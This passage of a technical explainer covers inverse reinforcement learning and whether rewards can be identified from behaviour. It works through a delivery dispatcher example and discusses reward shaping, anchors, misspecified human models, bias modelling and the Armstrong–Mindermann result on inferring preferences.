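| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |

The best rival method without a checker reached 49.3% on DeepMath, so the learned critic's lead there is 8 points rather than 15. Comparing answers in pairs mattered because a critic that judged one answer at a time became unreliable as the policy improved, and with the smallest model DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9%.

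*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less consistent gains from an AIRL-style reward across three models and three sets of questions. On school mathematics, the version with sparse rewards beat fine-tuning by about 14 to 16 points. On general knowledge and medical questions, it gained less than 2 points with two of the models and lost 2 to 4 points with Llama 3.1. An external checker of correct answers did better in all nine cases.

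So a learned reward seems to help most where the examples show only good answers and the model has to find its own way of reaching them. But these projects use the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning to get better answers, rather than to find out what the experts were aiming at. The critic's standard is spread over billions of parameters, and Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work.

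### Demonstrations and comparisons together

The shared softmax formula of Jeon and colleagues treats a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, and most tasks have far too many options to sum over. Researchers commonly train a program on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, but the second stage may erase what the program learned in the first.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replaced that choice set with one the program can list. They treat a good demonstration as preferred to everything the program itself has tried so far, and a bad one as worse than all of it. The probability for a good demonstration *d* is

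exp(β*R*(*d*)) / (exp(β*R*(*d*)) + Σ exp(β*R*(*k*))),

where *R* is the total reward and the sum runs over the program's own attempts *k* and any demonstrations ranked lower. Comparisons use the same formula with two items. The program fits the reward to all the feedback at once, trains on that reward, adds its new attempts to the list and fits again.

They tested this on four simulated tasks, including the ant and a lunar lander, with 16 runs of each setting. Their method beat the usual two-stage training and an adversarial alternative on all four tasks when given both comparisons and good demonstrations. The best mixture of feedback depended on the task. Good demonstrations alone worked best for the ant and the lander, adding comparisons helped a simulated running robot, and a task about avoiding a cliff benefited from every kind of feedback, including bad demonstrations.

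No people took part in these tests. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward using the same softmax formula that the method assumes, so the feedback contained only the kind of error that formula describes. The demonstrations came from programs already trained on the true reward. With a real driver, the assumption that a demonstration is better than every attempt by the learning program could also fail. If the learning program finds a better route than the driver's, the method still treats the driver's route as better and fits the reward to score the improved route lower.

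## What behaviour leaves undetermined

A longer record would narrow the dispatcher's *w* further, but some questions would stay open however long the record got. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one objective. Suppose we have watched the driver long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every situation. Suppose too that the behavioural model is right, since errors in it are a separate problem.

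### Rewards that fit any behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits a driver who always takes the action with the best total reward, a problem Ng and Russell's method had to allow for. If every trip has the same number of steps, any other constant reward fits too, because all policies then tie for best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a less obvious case. If the driver has one favourite action in each state, giving that action any positive reward and every other action zero makes the driver's behaviour optimal, whatever that behaviour is.

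The softmax model rules out the constant reward, because a softmax chooser with nothing to choose between would pick all actions equally often. But another reward fits any softmax behaviour perfectly, namely the logarithm of the observed policy:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*).

Each of these rewards is the log of a choice probability, so their exponentials add up to 1 in every state. Since log 1 is 0, the soft Bellman equation holds when every state has a value of zero. *Q* then equals log π, and applying the softmax formula to it gives π.

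We can try this on the earlier driver. The driver took the ring road on five mornings out of ten and went through the square on the other five, twice by the front street and three times by the back street.

| Action | Reward from kilometres and hard stops | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| Road to the square | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| Front street | −2.91 | −0.92 |
| Back street | −2.50 | −0.51 |

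Both columns predict the same choices at both junctions. In the first, the road to the square carries a small penalty but leads to streets with large penalties, so the driver has to look ahead. The second is behavioural cloning written as a reward, because each number only restates how often the driver made a particular choice, and the driver has no reason to look ahead.

### Why shaping changes nothing

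A single formula connects the two columns. Let *h* be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

fits the behaviour exactly as well as *r* does. Here E averages over the states the action might lead to. Rawat and Rust trace this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who named it potential-based reward shaping. To get the second column from the first, set *h* equal to the value *V* of each state. The square is worth −1.99 and the trip ends at the customer, so the front street becomes −2.91 + 0 + 1.99 = −0.92.

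Shaping leaves behaviour alone because it lowers the value of each state by *h*(*s*), which gives

*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*).

The values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Over a whole trip, any gain or loss from *h* when the driver arrives somewhere cancels out when the driver leaves.

Cao and colleagues proved that there are no other possibilities for a softmax chooser in a known environment. For every possible value function, exactly one reward function fits the policy. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers and leaves *n* free. The table has four rewards and two junctions, so two numbers are free.

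The choices of a driver who never errs leave even more about the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same. If the data contain only optimal actions, we can also make any rejected action worse by as much as we like without changing the data. If a driver instead chooses by softmax and takes the worse road on 12% of mornings, we can calculate from that frequency how much worse the road is. Noise therefore helps us identify the reward, provided it has exactly the form the model assumes.

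### What happens when the roads change

As long as the roads stay the same, software could use any of these rewards and drive like the driver. If the roads change so that an action leads somewhere else, software using some of these rewards may no longer drive as the driver would.

Suppose a driver at a depot can take the highway to X, with a reward of −10, or a town road to Y, with a reward of −12. From either place, the trip ends with a further reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted, so the driver prefers the highway.

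Shaping this reward with *h*(X) = −5 and *h* = 0 everywhere else changes the reward for the highway to −10 − 5 = −15 and the reward for leaving X to 0 + 5 = +5. All other rewards stay the same. A program that learned the shaped reward from the driver's choices would fit those choices perfectly.

Then the city reroutes the roads, so that the highway leads to Y and the town road leads to X.

| | Total under the true reward | Total under the learned reward |
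|---|---|---|
| Before: highway, then X | −10 | −15 + 5 = −10 |
| Before: town road, then Y | −12 | −12 |
| After: highway, then Y | −10 | −15 |
| After: town road, then X | −12 | −12 + 5 = −7 |

The driver would still take the highway, but the learned reward now ranks the town road 8 points above it. The learned reward had scored the highway 5 points too low and X 5 points too high, and these errors cancelled out only while the highway led to X.

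No amount of extra driving on the old roads would have revealed the error. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because its main advantage over copying behaviour was supposed to be that a reward still applies when circumstances change. The log of the policy is just as unreliable under such changes, since it is also a shaped version of the true reward.

This can also happen when outcomes are random. Suppose a road leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the reward can depend on where the driver ends up. Adding 4 points for arriving at X and subtracting 4 for arriving at Y leaves the average unchanged, so we can't infer the change from the driver's choices. If roadworks then raise the probability of X to 75%, the altered reward makes the road look 2 points better than it is. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on the destination, the learned reward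 can have any average for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Their result requires such rewards, but the rerouting example doesn't, so restricting rewards to states and actions isn't enough to make them safe to transfer.

### The same decision a thousand times

Inverse optimisation, which scores finished plans, avoids this confusion but can leave the value of *w* ambiguous. If the dispatcher faced day 1 a thousand times and took route B each time, we would still know only that *w* is at least 3.

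*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies the case where one person faces the same problem repeatedly and the records are noisy, such as a patient who writes down what they eat every day for months. If the objective and constraints are linear and the feasible region is bounded, almost every possible objective has a single best decision, which lies at a corner of the region. That corner stays optimal when the objective's weights change slightly, so the cone of objectives compatible with it always has some width.

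More observations help estimate the decision. Under a squared-error fit, the bound on the expected estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many diet records halve the bound. However, additional records do not change the size of the cone around the true decision.

Whole-number decisions also have such cones. *Inverse Optimization with Discrete Decisions* (Chua and Zhu, 2025) gives an example in which two whole numbers must satisfy *x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ ≤ 3.1 and *x*₂ ≤ 2.2, and the observed decision is 2 for each. The numbers could be batches of two products that a plant makes each day to maximise profit. The plant made two batches of each when it could have made three of the first and none of the second, so a batch of the first is at most twice as profitable as a batch of the second. If neither product loses money, every profit ratio within that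 limit fits the decision, and another year of identical days would not narrow the range.

A program sometimes returns a single objective, even when the behaviour fits many, because of how it scales the weights. Ahmadi and colleagues give a case with two costs in which the cone of compatible objectives is two-dimensional, but requiring both costs to be nonnegative leaves only objectives in which the second cost is zero. Unless we know independently that costs can't be negative, that zero comes from the scaling rule and isn't evidence of what the person values.

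The dispatcher's second morning was useful because it offered a different trade-off. Seeing choices in varied problems can shrink the cone of values consistent with the behaviour, which repeating the same problem can't do. Most remedies for this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning also add information that the original behaviour didn't contain.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

One remedy is to know the reward for one action in every state, often called an anchor action. Suppose we know that the back street is worth −2.5. The driver takes it from the square with probability 0.6, and under the softmax model the value of a state is

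*V*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, anchor) − log π(anchor | *s*).

The square's value is therefore −2.5 + 0.51 = −1.99. The front street has probability 0.4, so its reward must be −0.92 − 1.99 = −2.91, the figure in the table. In a larger problem, the anchors give one equation for each unknown state value. Once we have the values, *h* is fully determined.

The anchor has to be right, but we can't use behaviour to check it. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) illustrate the effect of a wrong anchor with a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. The firm pays to enter, pays fixed costs while it stays and recovers a scrap value when it leaves. Data on scrap values are extremely rare, so economists often set them to zero. This makes entering look less attractive than it is, so the estimated cost of entering has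 to fall, sometimes below zero, to fit the entry we observe.

The fitted model reproduces the firm's behaviour perfectly, but it can get the sign wrong when predicting the effect of a subsidy that covers a fixed percentage of entry costs. If the estimated entry cost is negative, a subsidy that cuts it by a fifth makes entry less attractive in the model. Setting fixed costs to zero instead inflates both the entry cost and the scrap value, so the model exaggerates how often firms would enter and leave under the subsidy.

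Another approach is to limit the reward to a few features, as the dispatcher's formula does. A reward built only from kilometres and hard stops cannot include an arbitrary bonus of 5 points for leaving X. This works if the features are the right ones and vary enough. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that such restrictions, if correct, allow many predictions that would otherwise be impossible.

A related restriction requires the reward to depend only on the state, as in the proof behind adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly when this determines the reward up to a constant. They also showed that data can contradict the restriction, because an observed policy might not fit any reward of this form. Being testable is an advantage over the anchor, which fits any softmax policy whatever value we give it.

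### Watching in a second environment

If the city does reroute the roads, we can watch what the driver does next. Write H and T for the rewards of the highway and the town road, and X and Y for the rewards of leaving those places. Under the softmax model, the driver's choice frequencies reveal the difference between the two totals, which is 2 both before and after the change:

before: (H + X) − (T + Y) = 2

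after: (H + Y) − (T + X) = 2.

Adding the equations gives H − T = 2, and subtracting them gives X = Y. The highway really is 2 points better, and neither place is better to leave than the other. The shaped reward also gives 2 before the change, but −8 after it. It predicts that the driver will almost never take the highway again, when in fact the driver goes on taking it on 88% of mornings. (We still can't tell whether both roads are a little worse and both exits a little better, but no choice between these routes depends on that.)

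Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if the person has the same reward in both and the environments differ enough. The constant is harmless in their setting because the process never ends. But a delivery ends, and an extra point per block could keep a van driving forever, as in the earlier example of driving clips.

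Each environment has its own unknown value for every state, and each state-action pair gives one equation linking the two environments' values. The environments differ enough if these equations determine at least one environment's values up to an added constant. If they barely meet this condition, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward, so we would have learned little from moving the town road's exit by a few metres.

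In practice, the weakest assumption is probably that the reward stays the same. A rerouted highway may also be newer, quieter or full of drivers who haven't learned the new layout. The second set of choices then reflects a different reward, and combining it with the first would give a wrong answer or none. Rawat and Rust call the ability to run such experiments on people a luxury.

### Comparing people who look different distances ahead

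Observing a second person can help distinguish between rewards, just as observing a second environment can. Suppose another driver has the same reward but cares only about the next leg, so γ is 0. Under the true reward, this driver compares −10 with −12 and prefers the highway. Under the shaped reward, the driver would compare −15 with −12 and prefer the town road, because the 5 points at X come too late to matter. Seeing this driver take the highway therefore rules out the shaped reward, which the far-sighted driver's choices could not do.

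Cao and colleagues showed that observing two people with different discount factors can identify their reward, as observing choices under two sets of transitions can, if we know the factors and both people share the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the discount factors and the rewards. But it is a strong assumption that two drivers share a reward, since one who seems to ignore what comes later may instead dislike the highway less than the other does.

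We can observe several horizons from one person if the task has a deadline. With three trips left in a shift, a driver has more future to consider than with one trip left, so comparing choices made at different times lets us separate immediate rewards from later ones. This works only if the reward stays the same during the shift, we know what finishing is worth to the driver, and the possible movements are varied enough. If a van can only alternate between depots and customers, we could raise the reward equally at every depot and lower it equally at every customer without changing any of the driver's choices.

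Skalse and colleagues also considered asking people to compare clips. If people compare summed rewards with softmax noise, and we can show them any clips, including a single step against an empty clip, their answers determine the reward for every possible step. Comparisons of whole trips from the depot don't determine it, because shaping adds the same amount to each trip's total. Comparing first legs would reveal the shaped reward, since −15 is worse than −12.

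This depends on people comparing sums of reward. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, shaping again has no effect on their choices, because it changes the reward during the clip and the best totals available before and after it by amounts that cancel exactly.

### Predictions that survive

We often don't need to know the exact reward, because every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to our question. For example, shaping is harmless for software that only has to drive well on existing roads. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which predictions about changed circumstances, or counterfactuals, are the same under every reward that fits the data.

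Both columns of the first table still make the same predictions after a known addition to the reward or the removal of an action. Suppose the driver's employer pays a bonus for using the front street, and we know that it is worth 1 point to the driver, or as much as saving 2 km. If we add 1 to the front street in each column, both predict that the driver will head for the square on 63% of mornings instead of half. If the back street closes instead, both predict 29%. Shaping doesn't affect the predictions in either case because each available action still leads where it did before.

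Predictions about percentage changes usually fail. Suppose a subsidy covers a tenth of the cost of taking the ring road. In the first column that is worth 0.3 points and raises the ring road's share from 50% to 57%. In the second it is worth 0.07 points and raises the share to 52%. We can't calculate a tenth of a cost without knowing the cost, and choices reveal only differences. Predictions about changed transitions generally fail too, as in the rerouted roads example, and so do most predictions about what one group would do with another group's rewards.

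Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of whether American landowners plant crops, which assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. Farmland resale prices, which they used as a measure of what owners expect to earn from the land, contradicted this assumption. The original model and the version that used resale prices predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would bring, and some of those responses were in opposite directions.

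Even if we predict behaviour correctly, we may also be unable to tell whether people are better off. Shaping changes the value of a state by *h*(*s*) without changing what anyone does there. A rerouting plan could therefore look good or bad for drivers depending on which reward we picked from those that fit their behaviour.

When rewards that fit the data lead to different predictions, researchers can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute the lowest and highest outcomes over all rewards that fit the data and satisfy mild conditions, such as that entering a market costs something. The 2026 paper *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* describes how to choose the assumptions that would make a given prediction least sensitive to mistakes. Neither approach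 determines what to do when the range is wide, which is a question about decisions under uncertainty.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues tested their method on an older study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout. Das, Roberts and Tybout had compared three subsidies and found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. The ranking held under weaker assumptions, as long as what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting could give the highest return.

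## Separating preferences from mistakes, false beliefs and habits

Even with the right behavioural model, unlimited data can be consistent with several objectives. With real people, we also lack the right model. The dispatcher may be misinformed, rushed or acting out of habit, so we have to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it from the same record.

On day 1 the dispatcher accepted 6 extra kilometres on route B to avoid two hard stops, and on day 2 chose route A rather than accept 10 extra kilometres to avoid one. A *w* of 5 explains both choices. But suppose that roadworks on route A ended in the spring and nobody has told the dispatcher, who still counts them as *d* extra kilometres. The two choices then require only that

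day 1: 2*w* + *d* ≥ 6

day 2: *w* + *d* ≤ 10.

If *d* is 0, *w* is between 3 and 10, as before. But *w* = 0 with *d* = 8 fits just as well, and in that case the dispatcher doesn't mind hard parking and would have taken route A on day 1 if told that the road was clear.

A longer record may not expose the false belief. Suppose a dispatcher with *w* = 0, *d* = 8 and a β of 0.5 per kilometre faces these two mornings repeatedly. Route B on day 1 and route A on day 2 each seem 2 km better than the alternative, so the dispatcher picks each one 73% of the time. A program with no information about the roadworks can match both frequencies exactly by setting *w* to 5.3 and β to 0.21. Those values describe someone who dislikes hard parking and is rather careless, and more mornings of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

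The dispatcher may also be acting from habit. During the roadworks they may have adopted a rule to take route B unless it adds ten kilometres or more, and they may still follow it while knowing that the road is open. Telling the dispatcher that the road is open would change their choices if they had a false belief, but not if they were acting from habit or disliked hard parking. To separate those two, we could look at a morning when both routes have the same number of hard stops and route B is longer. Only a dispatcher acting from habit would then have a reason to take route B. These tests work because we have a short list of possible explanations.

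### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such a list. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Even an observer who knows the person's policy perfectly cannot rule out any reward, because the planner could be one that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

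Here are some of the pairs that fit the dispatcher's two mornings.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Short routes with few hard stops, *w* = 5 | Picks the best route |
| Short routes only | Picks the best route, but adds 8 km to route A for roadworks that have ended |
| Short routes only | Takes route B unless it adds ten kilometres or more |
| Nothing matters | Takes B on day 1 and A on day 2 regardless |
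| One point for each action the dispatcher actually took | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Long routes with many hard stops, *w* = 5 | Picks the worst route |

Nobody would seriously explain a real dispatcher's behavior in any of the last three ways. Scientists usually rule out far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann checked whether that would work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

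Their argument starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy and takes only one short extra instruction, so the policy is hardly more complex than the pair. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the reward "nothing matters" with a planner that lists the actions. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, and a preference for simplicity can't rule them out. The reversed pair in the last row adds only two minus signs, one in the reward and one in the planner, so it is about as simple as the pair it reverses.

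How the explanations compare in complexity depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the intended explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. They conjecture that the intended explanation is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, because a realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of a person's choices that separates wants from errors would have to include many such facts.

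The conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even with the sign reversal alone, simplicity gives a program no good reason to choose the dispatcher's objective over its exact opposite. Watching the person in more environments, which helped with the rerouted highway, doesn't solve this, because the planner can be wrong in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to software that acts for someone whose planner is completely unknown. Whatever the software does, there is a reward compatible with the person's behaviour under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

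### What people assume about one another

Yet people often judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. A colleague might suspect that the dispatcher dislikes parking or has outdated information about the roads, but not that the dispatcher loves terrible routes. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this objection. They argue that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. The theorem therefore rules out inference from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not inference by a program that starts with assumptions like ours.

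It isn't obvious which assumptions such a program should include. One plausible assumption is that people usually get better at a task with practice, so an expert's choices should fit the right reward better than a beginner's. Another is that someone who changes their mind immediately after learning a new fact was probably mistaken before. Both seem reasonable for dispatchers, but neither can be derived from a record of routes.

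People in one culture may also share assumptions that people in another do not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also describe work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people violate the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a program relied on people to identify their own mistakes, its results could therefore depend on what they had just heard.

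### How much damage a wrong model does

In practice, researchers pick a simple behavioural model and hope that small inaccuracies won't matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which inaccuracies the standard models can tolerate. They consider a program that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong behavioural model. Under their lenient test, the program succeeds if its inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. Their strict test requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if software can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

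| Model the program assumes | Errors it tolerates under the lenient test | Errors it tolerates under the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None (it can fail even when the model is correct) |
| Softmax, with the best possible continuation after each action | Any, if every action has some probability and the best ones are the most common | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, though they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

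The softmax model performs best. It correctly identifies the best action in each situation for anyone who chooses that action more often than any other single action, whatever mistakes they make. The dispatcher with the false belief doesn't meet this condition. If hard parking doesn't matter, route A is the better route on day 1, yet this dispatcher takes route B on 73% of such mornings.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the lenient test. Suppose someone can stop at a waypoint worth 1 point, one move away, or carry on to a goal five moves away. A person with a discount factor of 0.7 stops at the waypoint unless the goal is worth more than 4.2 points. If that person stops, a program that assumes a factor of 0.9 would infer that the goal is worth less than 1.5 points. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising,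 because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

These tests are all-or-nothing, so a reward that is wrong about a single pair of policies fails the strict test. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically. They still concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward.

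Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. They measure the difference between real and assumed behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two give to the person's actions. If actions can vary continuously, then for any data set there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value.

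The person in this proof is an odd one, however. Hong and colleagues constructed them by changing the assumed behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Such a driver might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 31.7 degrees, but not by 31.6 or 31.8. If we exclude people like this, the error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

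Here *c* is larger when the probability of the person's actions depends more sharply on the reward. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if increasing a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

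The bound on the divergence can also be loose. When the assumed discount factor γ differs from the true factor γ′, the bound contains 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). This term is about 100 when both factors are near 0.9 and about 10,000 when both are near 0.99, so the bound is much weaker for people who plan far ahead.

Hong and colleagues tested less contrived errors by simulating people in small grid worlds where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually replaced a near-optimal model with the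 imitation of the players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

That last test is somewhat favourable to the method because it moved the model in a straight line towards the correct one. A researcher who corrects one bias and misses another may not be moving the model in that direction.

Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Doubling every reward changes no decision but counts as a large error. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close, although they lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is often false.

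Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two sides allow different ranges of possible rewards. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the unknown was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Most of Skalse and Abate's results allow any reward function, so an error in the model can affect the answer in many more ways. They acknowledge that some of their negative results can disappear if the possible rewards are limited enough. This supports using a short formula like the dispatcher's, but doing so doesn't fully prevent such errors, since the false belief about the roadworks moved even a single weight from 0 to 5.3. The model was badly wrong in that case, because a well-informed dispatcher with *w* = 0 and β = 0.5 would take route B on about 5% of day 1 mornings, rather than 73%.

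### Putting the mistakes into the model

If we know what kind of mistake someone makes, we can include it in our model of how they choose. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) for people with false beliefs and people who give in to temptation. Their program uses Bayesian inference to estimate preferences, beliefs and biases together.

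They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward *R* that is *t* steps away is worth *R*/(1 + *kt*). Unlike discounting by a constant factor, this can reverse a preference as a reward gets closer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a large body of research finds that hyperbolic discounting describes people better, although most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant factor.

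An example similar to theirs, but with made-up numbers, shows how the inference works. A hungry driver can reach a doughnut shop in two steps. In the other direction, a vegetarian café is five steps away, and the road to it passes another branch of the same doughnut chain after three steps. The driver sets off towards the café, then stops at the second branch and buys a doughnut. A program that assumes consistent discounting can't easily explain this, because the first branch was nearer. It has to treat the trip as noise or infer that the driver especially likes the second branch.

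Let *k* be 1, and write *D* for the value of a doughnut and *C* for the value of a meal at the café. At the start, the near doughnut is worth *D*/3 and the café *C*/6, so setting off towards the café implies that *C* is more than 2*D*. At the door of the second branch, a doughnut is worth *D* and the café, still two steps away, is worth *C*/3, so stopping there implies that *C* is less than 3*D*. The driver therefore values the café at between two and three times as much as a doughnut and didn't foresee the temptation. Evans and colleagues also modelled people who do foresee it, and who might take a longer road to avoid the second branch. In their study, human participants who saw similar behaviour also explained it by systematic departures from optimal choice.

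Because the driver lapsed, we could infer both an upper and a lower limit on *C* from one trip. If the driver had discounted consistently and driven straight to the café, we could have inferred only the lower limit. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) investigated this effect more generally by describing various biases as changes to the Bellman equation and simulating people with those biases in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the result, knowing the type of a person's irrationality can let us infer their reward more accurately than if they were perfectly rational.

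The benefit depends on modelling the right type of bias. When Chan, Critch and Dragan instead assumed ordinary softmax noise, inference became dramatically worse. But in many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias and the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. The same was true of a program that modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness. If that holds outside simulations, a company might gain a lot just from finding out whether its dispatchers are short-sighted or badly informed, without measuring how strong the bias is.

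We would still need to know which biases to look for. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) by training a neural network planner on behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this requires an extra assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two. One was that the program is given the true reward for some tasks, so it can learn the person's biases from those and use them to infer the reward in other tasks. The other was that people are nearly rational, so training can start from a rational planner and adjust it.

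Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but this benefit was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network's approximation. That loss was partly due to the limitations of the networks available in 2019. A better network might reverse the comparison, but the method would still need one of the two assumptions.

### People who are still learning

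So far the dispatcher has made the same mistakes every morning, but someone new to a job makes different mistakes after a few months than at the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A program that treated every film choice as equal evidence of taste would underestimate how much the person likes thrillers.

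A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks over time. An observer can work out what is best for this person by assuming it is whatever they chose last time. The total loss from following this rule is only slightly greater than the learner's own. But no method can reliably recover how much better the best option is than the others. For example, once a viewer watches only thrillers, we can't tell whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

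The other kind is a softmax learner, whose estimates of the rewards become accurate but who keeps choosing worse options now and then. Here the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards by fitting them to how often the person has chosen each option so far, because the early experiments count for less and less. The observer has to know β and fix the total of the rewards in advance. The familiar advantage of noise therefore remains even when the person has to learn the rewards first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that the observer can also predict this learner's choice probabilities with a small total error.

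Both kinds of learner see the reward of each choice they make. That may be true of people choosing films, but a dispatcher who never hears how long the vans took can go on believing for years that there are roadworks. Habits cause the same problem, because a person who has stopped trying the alternative can't discover that it has improved. In such cases, the person's latest choice is no better a guide to their preferences than their first.

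### Several people who all fall short

Another approach assumes a limit on how far people's behaviour falls short of the best possible, without modelling their mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with several imperfect people and declare a limit for each. The program keeps only the reward functions under which every person's shortfall is within their limit.

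Suppose different dispatchers made the choices on days 1 and 2, and each choice may be up to 2 km worse than optimal. The day 1 choice then requires 6 ≤ 2*w* + 2, so *w* is at least 2. The day 2 choice requires *w* to be at most 12. Adding more people can narrow this range but not widen it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new person will narrow the set of possible rewards if that person does enough things nobody else did and has a small enough declared shortfall from optimal.

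As expected, the program can get close to the right set of rewards when some mixture of the people's behaviour is close to optimal. It can also do this when nobody is nearly optimal, if the people are imperfect in sufficiently different ways. For every seriously wrong reward, there must be somebody whose behaviour would exceed the declared limit under that reward. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method does well while maximum entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount.

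The guarantees depend on the declared limits being true. If the first dispatcher has *w* = 0 and believes there are roadworks, route B was 6 km worse than the best choice on day 1, so a declared limit of 2 km rules out the dispatcher's real objective. A limit of 6 km would keep it, but whoever set the limit would have to know that the dispatcher was making such a large mistake. Like Ng and Russell's method, this one needs a further rule to exclude rewards that value everything equally.

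### Recovering beliefs when the objective is known

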